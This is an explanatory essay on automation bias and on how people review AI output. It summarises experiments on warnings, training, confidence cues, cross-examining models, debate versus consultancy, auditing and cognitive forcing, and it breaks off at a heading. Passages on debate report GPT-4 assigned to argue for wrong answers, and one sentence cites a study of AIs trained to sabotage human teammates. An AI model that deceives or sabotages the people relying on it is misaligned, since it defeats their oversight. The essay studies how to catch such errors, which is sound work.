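A reviewer needs to know the AI's accuracy rate, p, to choose a sensible threshold for rejecting its outputs. If the extraction system is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who rejects a third of its figures is probably too suspicious. But the accuracy rate doesn't help the reviewer identify which 10% are wrong.

Telling people that an AI makes mistakes might also make them defer to it more. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. The aid made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

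On average, the students followed 3.92 of those six wrong recommendations, and only one student followed none. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy. They guessed that about 82% of its recommendations were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so telling them the true figure would have raised their opinion of it.

They seem to have lacked attention, since the tracking task ran throughout and following the aid let them skip checking the gauges. Students who used the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed only 0.18 of the same six.

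A published accuracy figure also goes out of date. It applies to one version of a model, tested on one set of documents with one definition of an error, and a new release can change the results. Suppose an update raises the extraction system's accuracy from 90% to 97%. The break-even bar, p / (1 − p), rises from 9 to about 32, so a reviewer who still uses the old figure will reject too many correct values. If the update instead makes the system worse at the tables this organisation uses, a reviewer who uses the old figure will trust the system too much.

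The new version may also make different kinds of mistakes, even if the average stays at 90%. So a figure should come with the version and test date, and someone has to repeat the test after each release. A vendor's benchmark score is no substitute, because the vendor measured it on other documents.

### Where the AI tends to fail

A system that is 90% accurate on average can be much less accurate on some kinds of figures. Suppose that 40 of the 200 figures in the invented file were restated (later corrected by the company), and that the system often copies the old number. It gets 16 of these wrong and only 4 of the other 160.

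A reviewer who knows this can use two thresholds, one for each kind of figure. The table uses the formula for the best threshold for each kind, with all values and costs equal and the same sensitivity as in Reviewer A's usual review, 2.17.

| | Restated figures (40) | Other figures (160) |
|---|---|---|
| Share right | 60% | 97.5% |
| Best β | 1.5 | 39 |
| Wrong figures caught | 13 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
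| Right figures rejected | 2 or 3 of 24 | Fewer than 1 of 156 |

That leaves about 9 errors in all: 6 wrong figures missed and 3 right figures rejected. With one threshold for everything, the best this reviewer could do, counting both kinds of error, was between 12 and 13. The reviewer has become no better at judging any single figure, and has only moved suspicion to where the errors are. (If restated figures are also harder to check, which is plausible, the gain will be smaller.)

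Experiments give this approach some support. Blanchard and colleagues report a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who gave people descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. The descriptions improved error detection and appropriate reliance across three kinds of task. In a hiring experiment, *Check the box!* (2023), people also checked more when they were given information about possible system errors.

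However, the evidence is thin. None of the studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review compared error-prone content with safer content in the same experiment, so nobody has shown that people direct their doubt as precisely as the table implies. An organisation also needs to test enough output to know where the model fails, and its description of those failures, like the accuracy figure, goes out of date when the model changes.

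### Practice with real failures

People can know about a weakness and still not act on it, so some researchers have tried training. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone on a flight simulator, under different instructions. Training about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced errors of commission (following a wrong instruction) but not errors of omission (missing what the system failed to announce). According to the summary in *Check the box!*, people who learned about the bias also did better than those who were only prompted to verify. Having a second crew member didn't reduce either type of error.

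That training consisted of explanation. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing a failure has more effect than hearing about one. Its 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. The researchers told all of them that the aid might fail and warned them to cross-check it. During training, the aid then missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

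In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. In these small groups, 8 of the 10 students who had only heard about failures (80%) overlooked that fault, compared with 2 of the 11 who had experienced them (18.2%). When the aid missed another fault three faults later, the rates were similar (22.2% and 18.2%), presumably because by then both groups had experienced a failure.

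Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched more closely when it reported nothing, but they did not check its diagnoses any more thoroughly. When the last fault came with a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely when the aid reported nothing.

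A practice file for the extraction system should therefore contain both wrong figures and restatements the system missed. An analyst trained only on wrong figures may still trust the system when it flags nothing.

Practice has a further limit, because people can check the relevant information and still miss the error. Students who spotted the wrong diagnosis had examined an average of 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. But a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to disprove it.

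A widely cited review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices. These experiments are consistent with that if "prevented" means eliminated entirely. Training sharply reduced one kind of error among Bahner and colleagues' students, but two of the eleven still missed the fault, and most of the eleven still followed the wrong diagnosis.

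### A signal on each case

A signal attached to each output can give the reviewer new evidence. The best test so far is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians with training in AI, which Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026. Their earlier trial had measured how much flawed advice hurt physicians' reasoning. In the new trial, each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

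The control group saw the recommendations alone. The treatment group also saw two cues, described in the trial's registry entry. The first was an "anchor" at the top of the panel, which gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. The second, below it, was a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. To produce these, the researchers averaged how confident three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) said they were in the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%.

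Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9; p = 0.016). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points on those cases. But the score averages sound and flawed cases, so it cannot show how many errors physicians caught or whether a red or orange light ever discouraged them from following good advice.

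It is also unclear whether the anchor, the traffic light or the combination produced the gain, because one group got both cues and the other got neither. The light seems the more likely cause, because it was the only cue that differed between good and bad recommendations. The anchor was misleading in one respect, because it came from standard datasets, while half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong. It would also have needed replacing since the researchers' earlier trial, which used ChatGPT-4o. Separating the effects of the two cues would take at least two more groups, one with only the anchor and one with only the light.

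The effect would probably be weaker in ordinary use. The researchers planted the errors, so the three models were judging mistakes that none of them had necessarily made. All three models may share real mistakes, particularly as GPT-5.1 was rating advice from its own product line. A shared mistake would get a green light, and a reviewer who has learned to rely on the colours might check it less than they would without a light.

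A signal that tracks errors poorly can make people more suspicious of all advice without making them much better at telling right from wrong. Bo and colleagues tested one such signal, highlighting words in red or pink if GPT-4o had given them a low probability. A low probability often means only that there were several good ways to phrase the sentence. On the logic questions, people who saw the highlighting resisted 62% of wrong advice, compared with 44% in the control group, but they also rejected 48% of right advice, compared with 34%. By the same formulas as before, their sensitivity was 0.36, close to the control group's 0.26, while their threshold was lower, at −0.13 compared with 0.28. They also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful, and spent longer on it.

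The wording of an AI's explanations can also signal how confident the model is. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments in which Steyvers and colleagues (2025) matched the confidence expressed in a language model's explanations to the model's internal confidence. This narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought the model was and how accurate it was.

### What the EU AI Act requires

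The EU AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14* text, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires providers to supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its "relevant capacities and limitations". They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, especially where the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

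The duty does not yet apply to any of these systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). A system that copies figures into an internal file would probably fall outside the rules.

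The experiments give little reason to think that a provider could meet the awareness requirement just by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. Bahner and colleagues warned every student to cross-check, and most of those who had not experienced a failure still missed the first fault. The requirement to convey a system's limitations is more promising, because it could justify describing where the system fails.

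*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act places the awareness duty on providers and that authorities would struggle to enforce it. It also argues that the Act neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. Context includes an analyst's workload, which is visible to the employer but not the provider.

### Rewriting a warning

The owner of the extraction system might begin with this:

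> AI can make mistakes. Please check important figures.

Using the invented test results, the owner could replace it with this:

> We tested version 4 of this software in November on 200 figures. It got 20 wrong. Sixteen of those were restated figures, where it had copied the old number. Before accepting a restated figure, click it to open the source page and compare the two. An amber mark means that a second program read a different number. The software sometimes overlooks a restatement, so read the notes to the accounts even if nothing is marked.

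No experiment has tested this text, but some evidence supports most of it. It names an error that reviewers can look for and an action they can take, which Kelley and colleagues' respondents wanted. The link to the source page makes checking easier, and Blanchard and colleagues found that source citations are associated with less reliance on wrong answers. The last sentence is included because watching for wrong figures may not help reviewers notice missing ones. Reviewers would probably learn this better from a practice file with both kinds of error.

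The owner should show the text when a reviewer starts and again when something in it changes, since reviewers will soon stop reading a paragraph repeated beside every figure. After an update, the owner has to remove the numbers from the text until someone has repeated the test. A separate test needs to measure how often the amber mark appears beside correct figures, because any warning can lower trust in correct output.

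Reviewers who follow this text will probably look less closely at the other 160 figures, 4 of which were wrong in the test. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff for an internal slide. If the figures are for a published report, the owner may want to add a sentence asking reviewers to compare every figure with its source.

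## Asking reviewers to attack the output or to investigate it

A reviewer who knows that most errors are in restated figures still has to decide how to approach one. The owner of the extraction system could give either of these instructions:

> Assume that this figure is wrong and find the mistake.

> Find out what the company reported. Collect what supports the software's figure and what counts against it, then decide.

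A reviewer told to take an adversarial stance ("Assume that this figure is wrong") starts from the assumption that the output is wrong or misleading and looks for the flaw. A reviewer told to take an investigative stance ("Find out what the company reported") gathers evidence for and against the output before judging it. Both may open the same page of the same report, but they expect different things from it, and the adversarial reviewer stops after finding a flaw, while the investigative reviewer continues until there is enough evidence to decide.

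Researchers don't use these names. The nearest match is in Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, who studied how people reply to chatbots such as ChatGPT. They distinguish checking, which means asking for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?"), from challenging, which means disputing the answer or offering a correction. A language model sorted the replies in nearly half a million exchanges. In about 369,000 of them the user was responding to a claim or recommendation they could have checked, and 28.7% of those replies checked or challenged it. The rest simply carried on. The features of an answer that went with more checking mostly went with more challenging too, so outside the laboratory the two seem to occur in similar circumstances. (The records don't show whether the chatbot was right, or whether people looked the answer up elsewhere.)

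The most relevant experiments tested parts of each approach, or mixtures of the two. None told one group of reviewers to attack a set of outputs and another group to investigate the same outputs, so any comparison has to combine results from different tasks.

### What each stance might fix

Attacking the output and investigating it are both possible remedies for confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who has just read the AI's answer, and knows that the AI is usually right, starts the review already believing that the answer is probably right.

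One remedy for confirmation bias is to consider the opposite, by asking how the answer could be wrong or what would support a different one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston as evidence that this reduces the bias. Reviewers told to attack the output have to consider the opposite, while those told to investigate it do so only if they look for evidence against it.

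Reviewers can also cross-examine the AI by asking it related questions and looking for contradictions. Someone who doubts a legal answer might ask for the rule in a new conversation, without mentioning the case, and then check whether the earlier answer fits it. Even a reviewer who knows no law can tell from a contradiction that at least one answer is wrong. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that the AI is right, because it can repeat the same mistake.

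Asking reviewers to attack the output can fail as Ma and colleagues' AI devil's advocate did, because a determined critic can find an objection to almost any output, including correct ones. A critic may also find a real flaw in the AI's reasoning and wrongly conclude that its answer is false.

Investigation can fail in ways that are harder to notice. A reviewer may collect facts that agree with the output without noticing that they would be true even if the output were wrong. The evidence may also come from the same AI, in which case it doesn't independently support the claim.

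### Cross-examining the model

Early evidence for cross-examination came from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people hard multiple-choice questions and an unreliable chatbot they could question however they liked. One task used exam questions from subjects such as law and medicine. The other used questions about a 5,000-word story, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read it all.

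| | People alone | Model asked directly | Model with its best prompting method | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Story questions | 49% | 59% | 67% | 77% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, and they described their methods. They asked for definitions and single facts before asking the question itself, so that a wrong answer would not sway them early. They asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between. They came to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. For questions about the stories, they asked for a quotation containing the answer and then looked for it in the text.

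These results come from eight people. Bowman and colleagues recruited ten but dropped one from each task for scoring far above the others without help, since the experiment needed people who knew less than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked, but few reviewers get such feedback at work. Questioning the model also left participants overconfident on the exam questions. When the group's combined confidence was at its maximum of 99%, its answers were right 81% of the time.

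Recchia and colleagues later obtained the transcripts and found that longer questioning was not associated with better answers. On the exam questions, people had sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who cleared the conversation at least once, as people do when cross-examining the model, were also less likely to be right. In a shorter version published later, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) add that accuracy was highest when people never consulted the model.

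They suggest a simpler explanation for the gains on the exam questions: people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise took the model's. A rough calculation shows that this could account for the gains. Suppose people knew the answers to 43% of the questions and guessed among four options on the rest, which gives their unaided score of 57%. If they kept the answers they knew and copied the model's on the others, and the model was right on 57% of those, they would score about 76%, close to their actual score of 75%.

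That doesn't prove that people did this. The model was probably worse than usual on questions that people couldn't answer, and people don't always know what they know, so pure copying might have scored lower. The transcripts also don't show that cross-examination did harm, because people presumably asked more about harder questions. But the result is no longer good evidence that questioning a model exposes its errors. The "keep what you know, copy the rest" strategy also becomes less useful as models improve, because the person knows better on fewer questions.

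On the story questions, by contrast, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. People who hadn't read the story had few answers of their own to keep, but they could search the text for the model's quotations. An analyst who can open the source report is in a similar position.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own test, with questions chosen so that few people would know the answers. In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first stated how likely each of two possible answers was to be correct. They then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and gave their final probabilities. They typically spent about seven minutes in total on each question.

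The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand, and gave each participant three that it had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. A tutorial taught them the tactics from Bowman and colleagues' experiment. One was to clear the conversation, because the model tended to stick to its mistakes.

Participants were right 55% of the time before consulting the model and 71% after questioning it. Always deferring to the model's original answer would have scored significantly higher, at 75%.

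Participants ended up right on 38% (72 of 192) of the questions that the model had originally got wrong. Their overall score implies that they rejected about 18% of its right answers. The first rate is about twice the second, but the break-even rule requires it to be three times as high when the AI is right 75% of the time.

Even that 38% overstates how well participants detected the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to believe it. Another 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information. In the remaining 40, participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Cross-examination can work, but it visibly worked on only about a fifth of the model's wrong answers.

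It may also work for a reason that has little to do with the reviewer's judgment. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 each participant's conversations and told it to imitate that person's way of questioning on 72 new questions. With the conversations of one participant, who had questioned the model at unusual length, its accuracy rose from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues think the long exchanges gave the model more steps in which to correct itself, as asking it to reason step by step does. (This was the best result from 192 participants, so luck may have contributed.)

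### Reading the case for both answers

Half of the participants in Study 1 also had to consider the opposite. Before questioning the model, they read two arguments it had written, one for each answer. The tutorial pointed out that at least one argument had to contain a problem, and that both might.

| | Without the two arguments | With the two arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Movement toward the model's answer (log-odds) | 1.60 | 1.07 |
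| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

Someone who began at 50% would end at about 83% after moving 1.60 log-odds toward the model's answer, and at about 74% after moving 1.07. So people who had read both arguments followed the model less strongly.

They were also more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong. If their accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, an overall gain of four points would mean a gain of about 16 points on these. But the overall gain was not statistically significant, and Recchia and colleagues had not planned the separate analysis of wrong answers. The experiment supports the claim that the arguments reduced deference, with some evidence that they did so when the model was wrong.

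It is harder to say whether the arguments improved sensitivity. Recchia and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when the model was right, which suggests that people were rejecting its answers more selectively. But they found no significant effect of the arguments on the gap between movement toward right answers and movement toward wrong ones. They also describe a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues that used weak language models as judges instead of people. Seeing a case against the answer helped those judges when the answer was wrong but made them less accurate when it was right.

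The group that read both arguments had a worse Brier score, which penalises people for putting a low probability on what turns out to be true. This was probably because they were less confident in a model that was right three times out of four. The worse score might not matter if reviewers only accept or reject each output, but it matters more if their confidence decides which outputs go to a specialist, because reviewers who doubted correct answers would send the specialist many outputs that didn't need checking.

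### Twenty minutes of research

The task in Study 2 was closer to investigation. Its 106 participants were freelancers screened with a small version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban translation. They gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. As before, the model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

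Participants were on average more confident in the model's answer after the research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some use, but it should have lowered their confidence in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the model's explanation, whether or not the claim settled the question.

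The instructions may have encouraged this at first. The researchers told the 67 people in the first wave to spend any leftover time verifying claims in the AI's answer that they hadn't yet investigated. For the remaining 39, the researchers dropped this instruction and added a bonus for right answers, but confidence in wrong answers still rose.

Final accuracy was 74%, about what participants would have scored by accepting every answer without reading it. If they spent the 20 minutes they were asked to, they did about 1,700 hours of research in total.

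Half of the participants also received six research questions, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. It marked some as high priority, such as looking up a key word, and others as low. This group scored 73%, no better than the rest, and in the first wave it scored significantly worse, 72% against 74%. The questions made participants' confidence shift less toward GPT-4's answers when those answers were right, but not when they were wrong.

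When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged only about 40% of the research questions likely to help a non-expert. A checklist written by someone who knew where the model failed might do better. But a reviewer who asks an AI which parts of its answer to check still depends on the system under review.

A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but its results suggest that people could find many of the answers through their own research, and that seeing the AI's answer first added little.

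### When the advisor argues for the wrong answer half the time

Participants in those studies expected a mostly reliable AI, but in other experiments, judges know that their advisor may be trying to mislead them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges to answer questions about short science-fiction stories that they could not read. In a "consultancy", the judge questioned one advisor who had read the story and was equally likely to be assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. In a "debate", two advisors argued for opposite answers. Advisors could support their claims with quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

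Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debating team, served as both judges and advisors. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest advisor. In a debate, an opponent who knows the story can point out a missing quotation, but a judge alone with a dishonest advisor has to guess that something is missing.

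The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the advisor. With AI, debate had no advantage, at 78% against 80% for consultancy. The consultancy results look odd when split by which answer the advisor defended:

| Advisor | Judges right when it defended the right answer | Judges right when it defended the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | About 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% |

(The 88% follows from the overall score if people defended each side equally often.)

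Judges caught GPT-4 lying more often than they believed it when it was honest. Michael and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 lied badly, and catching one lie was enough for judges to decide against it. When it was honest, judges who expected a lie could never be sure they had looked hard enough for one. This may be the clearest sign that expecting deception makes people reject good advice.

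It is still weak evidence. There were only 76 consultancies with GPT-4, about 38 of each kind, and a 13-point gap between groups that small could be due to chance. Every judge expected deception half the time, so we don't know how often unsuspecting judges would have rejected the same honest advice. GPT-4 also quoted much less of the story than human advisors did, which would make even a trusting judge hesitate.

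*Learning to Lie* (2025), a study of AI systems trained to sabotage their human teammates, reports that people grow suspicious when an AI behaves unexpectedly, for instance by missing an easy question.

Expecting deception was reasonable in Michael and colleagues' experiment, where half of the advice was wrong. In most workplaces, it would lead reviewers to reject too many right answers. Suppose judges kept the same rates with an AI that was right 90% of the time. They would catch 87% of its errors but reject 26% of its right answers, so they would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 90% if they accepted everything. Telling reviewers to "assume the AI is trying to mislead you" amounts to asking them to behave as if they were in the experiment.

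Judges in the debates also sometimes stopped too early, a mistake that any reviewer attacking an output could make. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, they stopped as soon as they had changed their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round after a judge changes their mind. Similarly, someone reviewing AI output could look for a reply to an objection before acting on the objection.

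Later work supports debate more than consultancy, with some reservations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also found an advantage for debate. In consultancy, where a single AI advises the judge, judges agreed more often with a stronger AI. This made them less accurate, because the AI still argued for the wrong answer half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) again found that debate did better than consultancy, and people judging claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after AI debates.

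*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured people's accuracy before and after debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). However, the debate judges started ten points below the consultancy judges and finished only nine points above them. Part of their improvement could be because their starting accuracy was low by chance.

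Consultancy may also be too easy to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that an AI forced to defend an answer it would not have chosen may defend it badly. A fairer comparison is "open consultancy", in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers, as an ordinary AI assistant does. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with another method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. Their own two attempts, the paired arguments and the research questions, had not beaten it either.

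### Auditors told to find failures

Auditors of AI systems take an adversarial stance as part of their job, trying to make a system fail so that its developers can fix it. For *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students, most of them new to auditing, to find as many failures as they could in a shopping chatbot. Each student worked alone for 12 minutes and with three AI helpers for another 12. One helper suggested attacks, a "Detector" decided whether the chatbot had failed and how badly, and a third drafted the report.

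With the helpers, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. The students judged success themselves, and with the helpers they did so after seeing the Detector's verdict. No independent expert judged the conversations. Some of the increase may therefore come from students counting more attacks as successes.

The students were much less critical of the helpers than of the chatbot. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. The Detector reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and in 96% of those the student recorded the same type of failure. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

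The 96% figure probably overstates the students' deference. They counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successes, so in most exchanges they kept the Detector's category without agreeing that the attack had worked. Some may have just left the field unchanged. The unedited reports are better evidence of deference, though a student could have read a draft carefully and found nothing to change.

Telling people to attack one system evidently doesn't make them suspicious of every system they use. A reviewer told to distrust the figures from extraction software might still accept without question the amber mark that a second program puts beside one of them. Adversarial instructions therefore have to specify which system they apply to, and in a process with several AI systems, someone also has to check the tools that reviewers use.

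### One answer, two reviewers

One question in Recchia and colleagues' Study 2 shows how both stances can go wrong over the same output. Participants had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The translations were identical except that A used *klaku* where B used *krixa*.

GPT-4 chose A. It explained the sentence phrase by phrase, then translated *klaku* as "cry" and *krixa* as "scream". The choice was sound, because *klaku* means to weep, while the dictionary defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling. The two reviewers below are invented, and neither knows any Lojban.

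The investigator sets out to verify the explanation and starts at the beginning.

| Claim in GPT-4's explanation | Could checking it separate A from B? |
|---|---|
| The opening words mean "At the funeral, I" | No, both translations contain them |
| The closing words limit what the speaker could do | No, both translations contain them |
| *Klaku* means "cry" | Yes |
| *Krixa* means "scream" | Yes |

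The investigator looks up the word for "funeral" and finds that GPT-4 was right. Checking the grammar of the closing words takes another ten minutes, and GPT-4 seems to be right about that too. The investigator is now fairly confident in A and accepts it, and A is correct. But if GPT-4 had chosen B and explained the shared words the same way, both checks would have had the same results, and the investigator would have accepted B just as confidently. This would produce the pattern in Study 2, where research raised confidence in wrong answers.

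The attacker assumes that A is wrong and goes straight to the words that differ, which is a better place to start. The entry for *krixa* reads "cries out", and adds that someone who does it is "a crier". GPT-4 had translated the word as "scream", which concealed that *krixa* also means "cry". Having found this flaw, the attacker switches to B and stops. The objection to GPT-4's wording is fair, but A is still the better translation. One more search, for *klaku*, would have shown why, just as one more round might have prevented mistakes by some of the judges who stopped their debates early.

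Suppose the attacker instead questions GPT-4, by opening a new conversation and asking what *krixa* means without mentioning the funeral. If the reply is "to cry out", it seems to contradict "scream", and the attacker may again reject A. If the reply is "scream", the attacker has learned only that GPT-4 is consistent. The dictionary is better evidence because it doesn't depend on GPT-4.

A good reviewer would combine the two approaches. They would ask what would be different if the output were wrong, as an attacker does, then look up both possibilities in an independent source before deciding, as an investigator should. Recchia and colleagues published part of a screen recording in which a participant began this way, by searching for *klaku* and *krixa* together.

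The same approach suits the extraction system. Suppose that the software gives a company's 2024 revenue as 412 million. An investigator finds 412 million in the 2024 report and accepts it. But the software's usual mistake is to copy a number that the company later restated, and in that case the 2024 report would still show 412 million. The place to look is the 2025 report, which gives the previous year's revenue again. An instruction could direct reviewers there without telling them what to expect:

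> For each restated figure, find the same item in the following year's report. If the numbers differ, read the note explaining the change before deciding which one belongs in the file.

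## Requiring reviewers to decide first or write down reasons

An instruction to check the following year's report helps only if the reviewer follows it. The owner of the extraction system usually can't tell, because an accepted figure looks the same whether or not the reviewer checked it. The owner could instead change the software so that it hides its figure until the reviewer has entered their own, or requires a written reason before saving a decision.

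Researchers call a required step like this cognitive forcing because it interrupts quick acceptance and gives people a reason to think. Medicine and aviation used such steps before AI researchers did. For example, a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

### The original experiment

Later studies of forcing steps build on an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with a similar-tasting one with fewer carbohydrates. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested removing the wrong ingredient.

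Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to take one of three forcing steps:

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| On demand | The suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button |
| Update | The participant decided alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer |
| Wait | The suggestion appeared after 30 seconds |

The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom used two of the designs.

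| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient it suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: made the whole swap it suggested | – | 30% | 26% |
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps cut misses on the first choice by 16 percentage points, but the fall in misses on the whole swap was not significant. Even with a forcing step, people did much worse than those without AI on the meals the AI got wrong. The three steps didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting 30 seconds.

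Across all meals, the forcing steps barely changed how often people chose the right ingredient, so people must have lost most of what they gained on the AI's wrong suggestions by doing worse on its right ones. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% of the time with a forcing step. Out of 100 meals, a forcing step added about five right choices where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right. Someone who always removed the ingredient the AI suggested would have been right 75% of the time.

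Participants rated the designs with forcing steps as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less, but neither difference was significant. Buçinca says in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, that participants disliked the steps, which sounds like a stronger reaction than these averages show. The article also reports that the steps most helped people who were already inclined to reason things through.

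The "update" step is the judge-advisor design, so most experiments on AI advice already include a forcing step. Its drawback is that people can stick with their mistakes. Berger and colleagues found that people often kept a wrong first answer when the AI was right. Reviewers who decide first also do the work the AI was supposed to save them, so the step makes most sense for a small set of outputs that are often wrong.

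### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation for why people accept wrong output. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer, or of doing the task themselves, against what they would gain from it. Accepting the AI's answer takes almost no effort, so if checking it takes as much work as doing the task, many people won't check.

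In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. In easy mazes, people missed as many of the AI's errors with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, where checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze, people missed fewer errors when they had an explanation, and fewer still when the explanation was easier to follow.

On this account, forcing steps work by making quick acceptance less attractive, because someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway saves little by not thinking. The alternative is to make checking easier, as the link to the source page does in the extraction system. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that the steps Buçinca and colleagues tested reduced reliance on correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, and that people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Asking reviewers which step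 they prefer is therefore a poor way to choose one.

A follow-up, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, used incomplete explanations that forced people to work out the rest themselves. In the study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. The researchers were concerned that explanations can make people careless, and the partial explanations reduced misses.

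### Questions about the AI's plan

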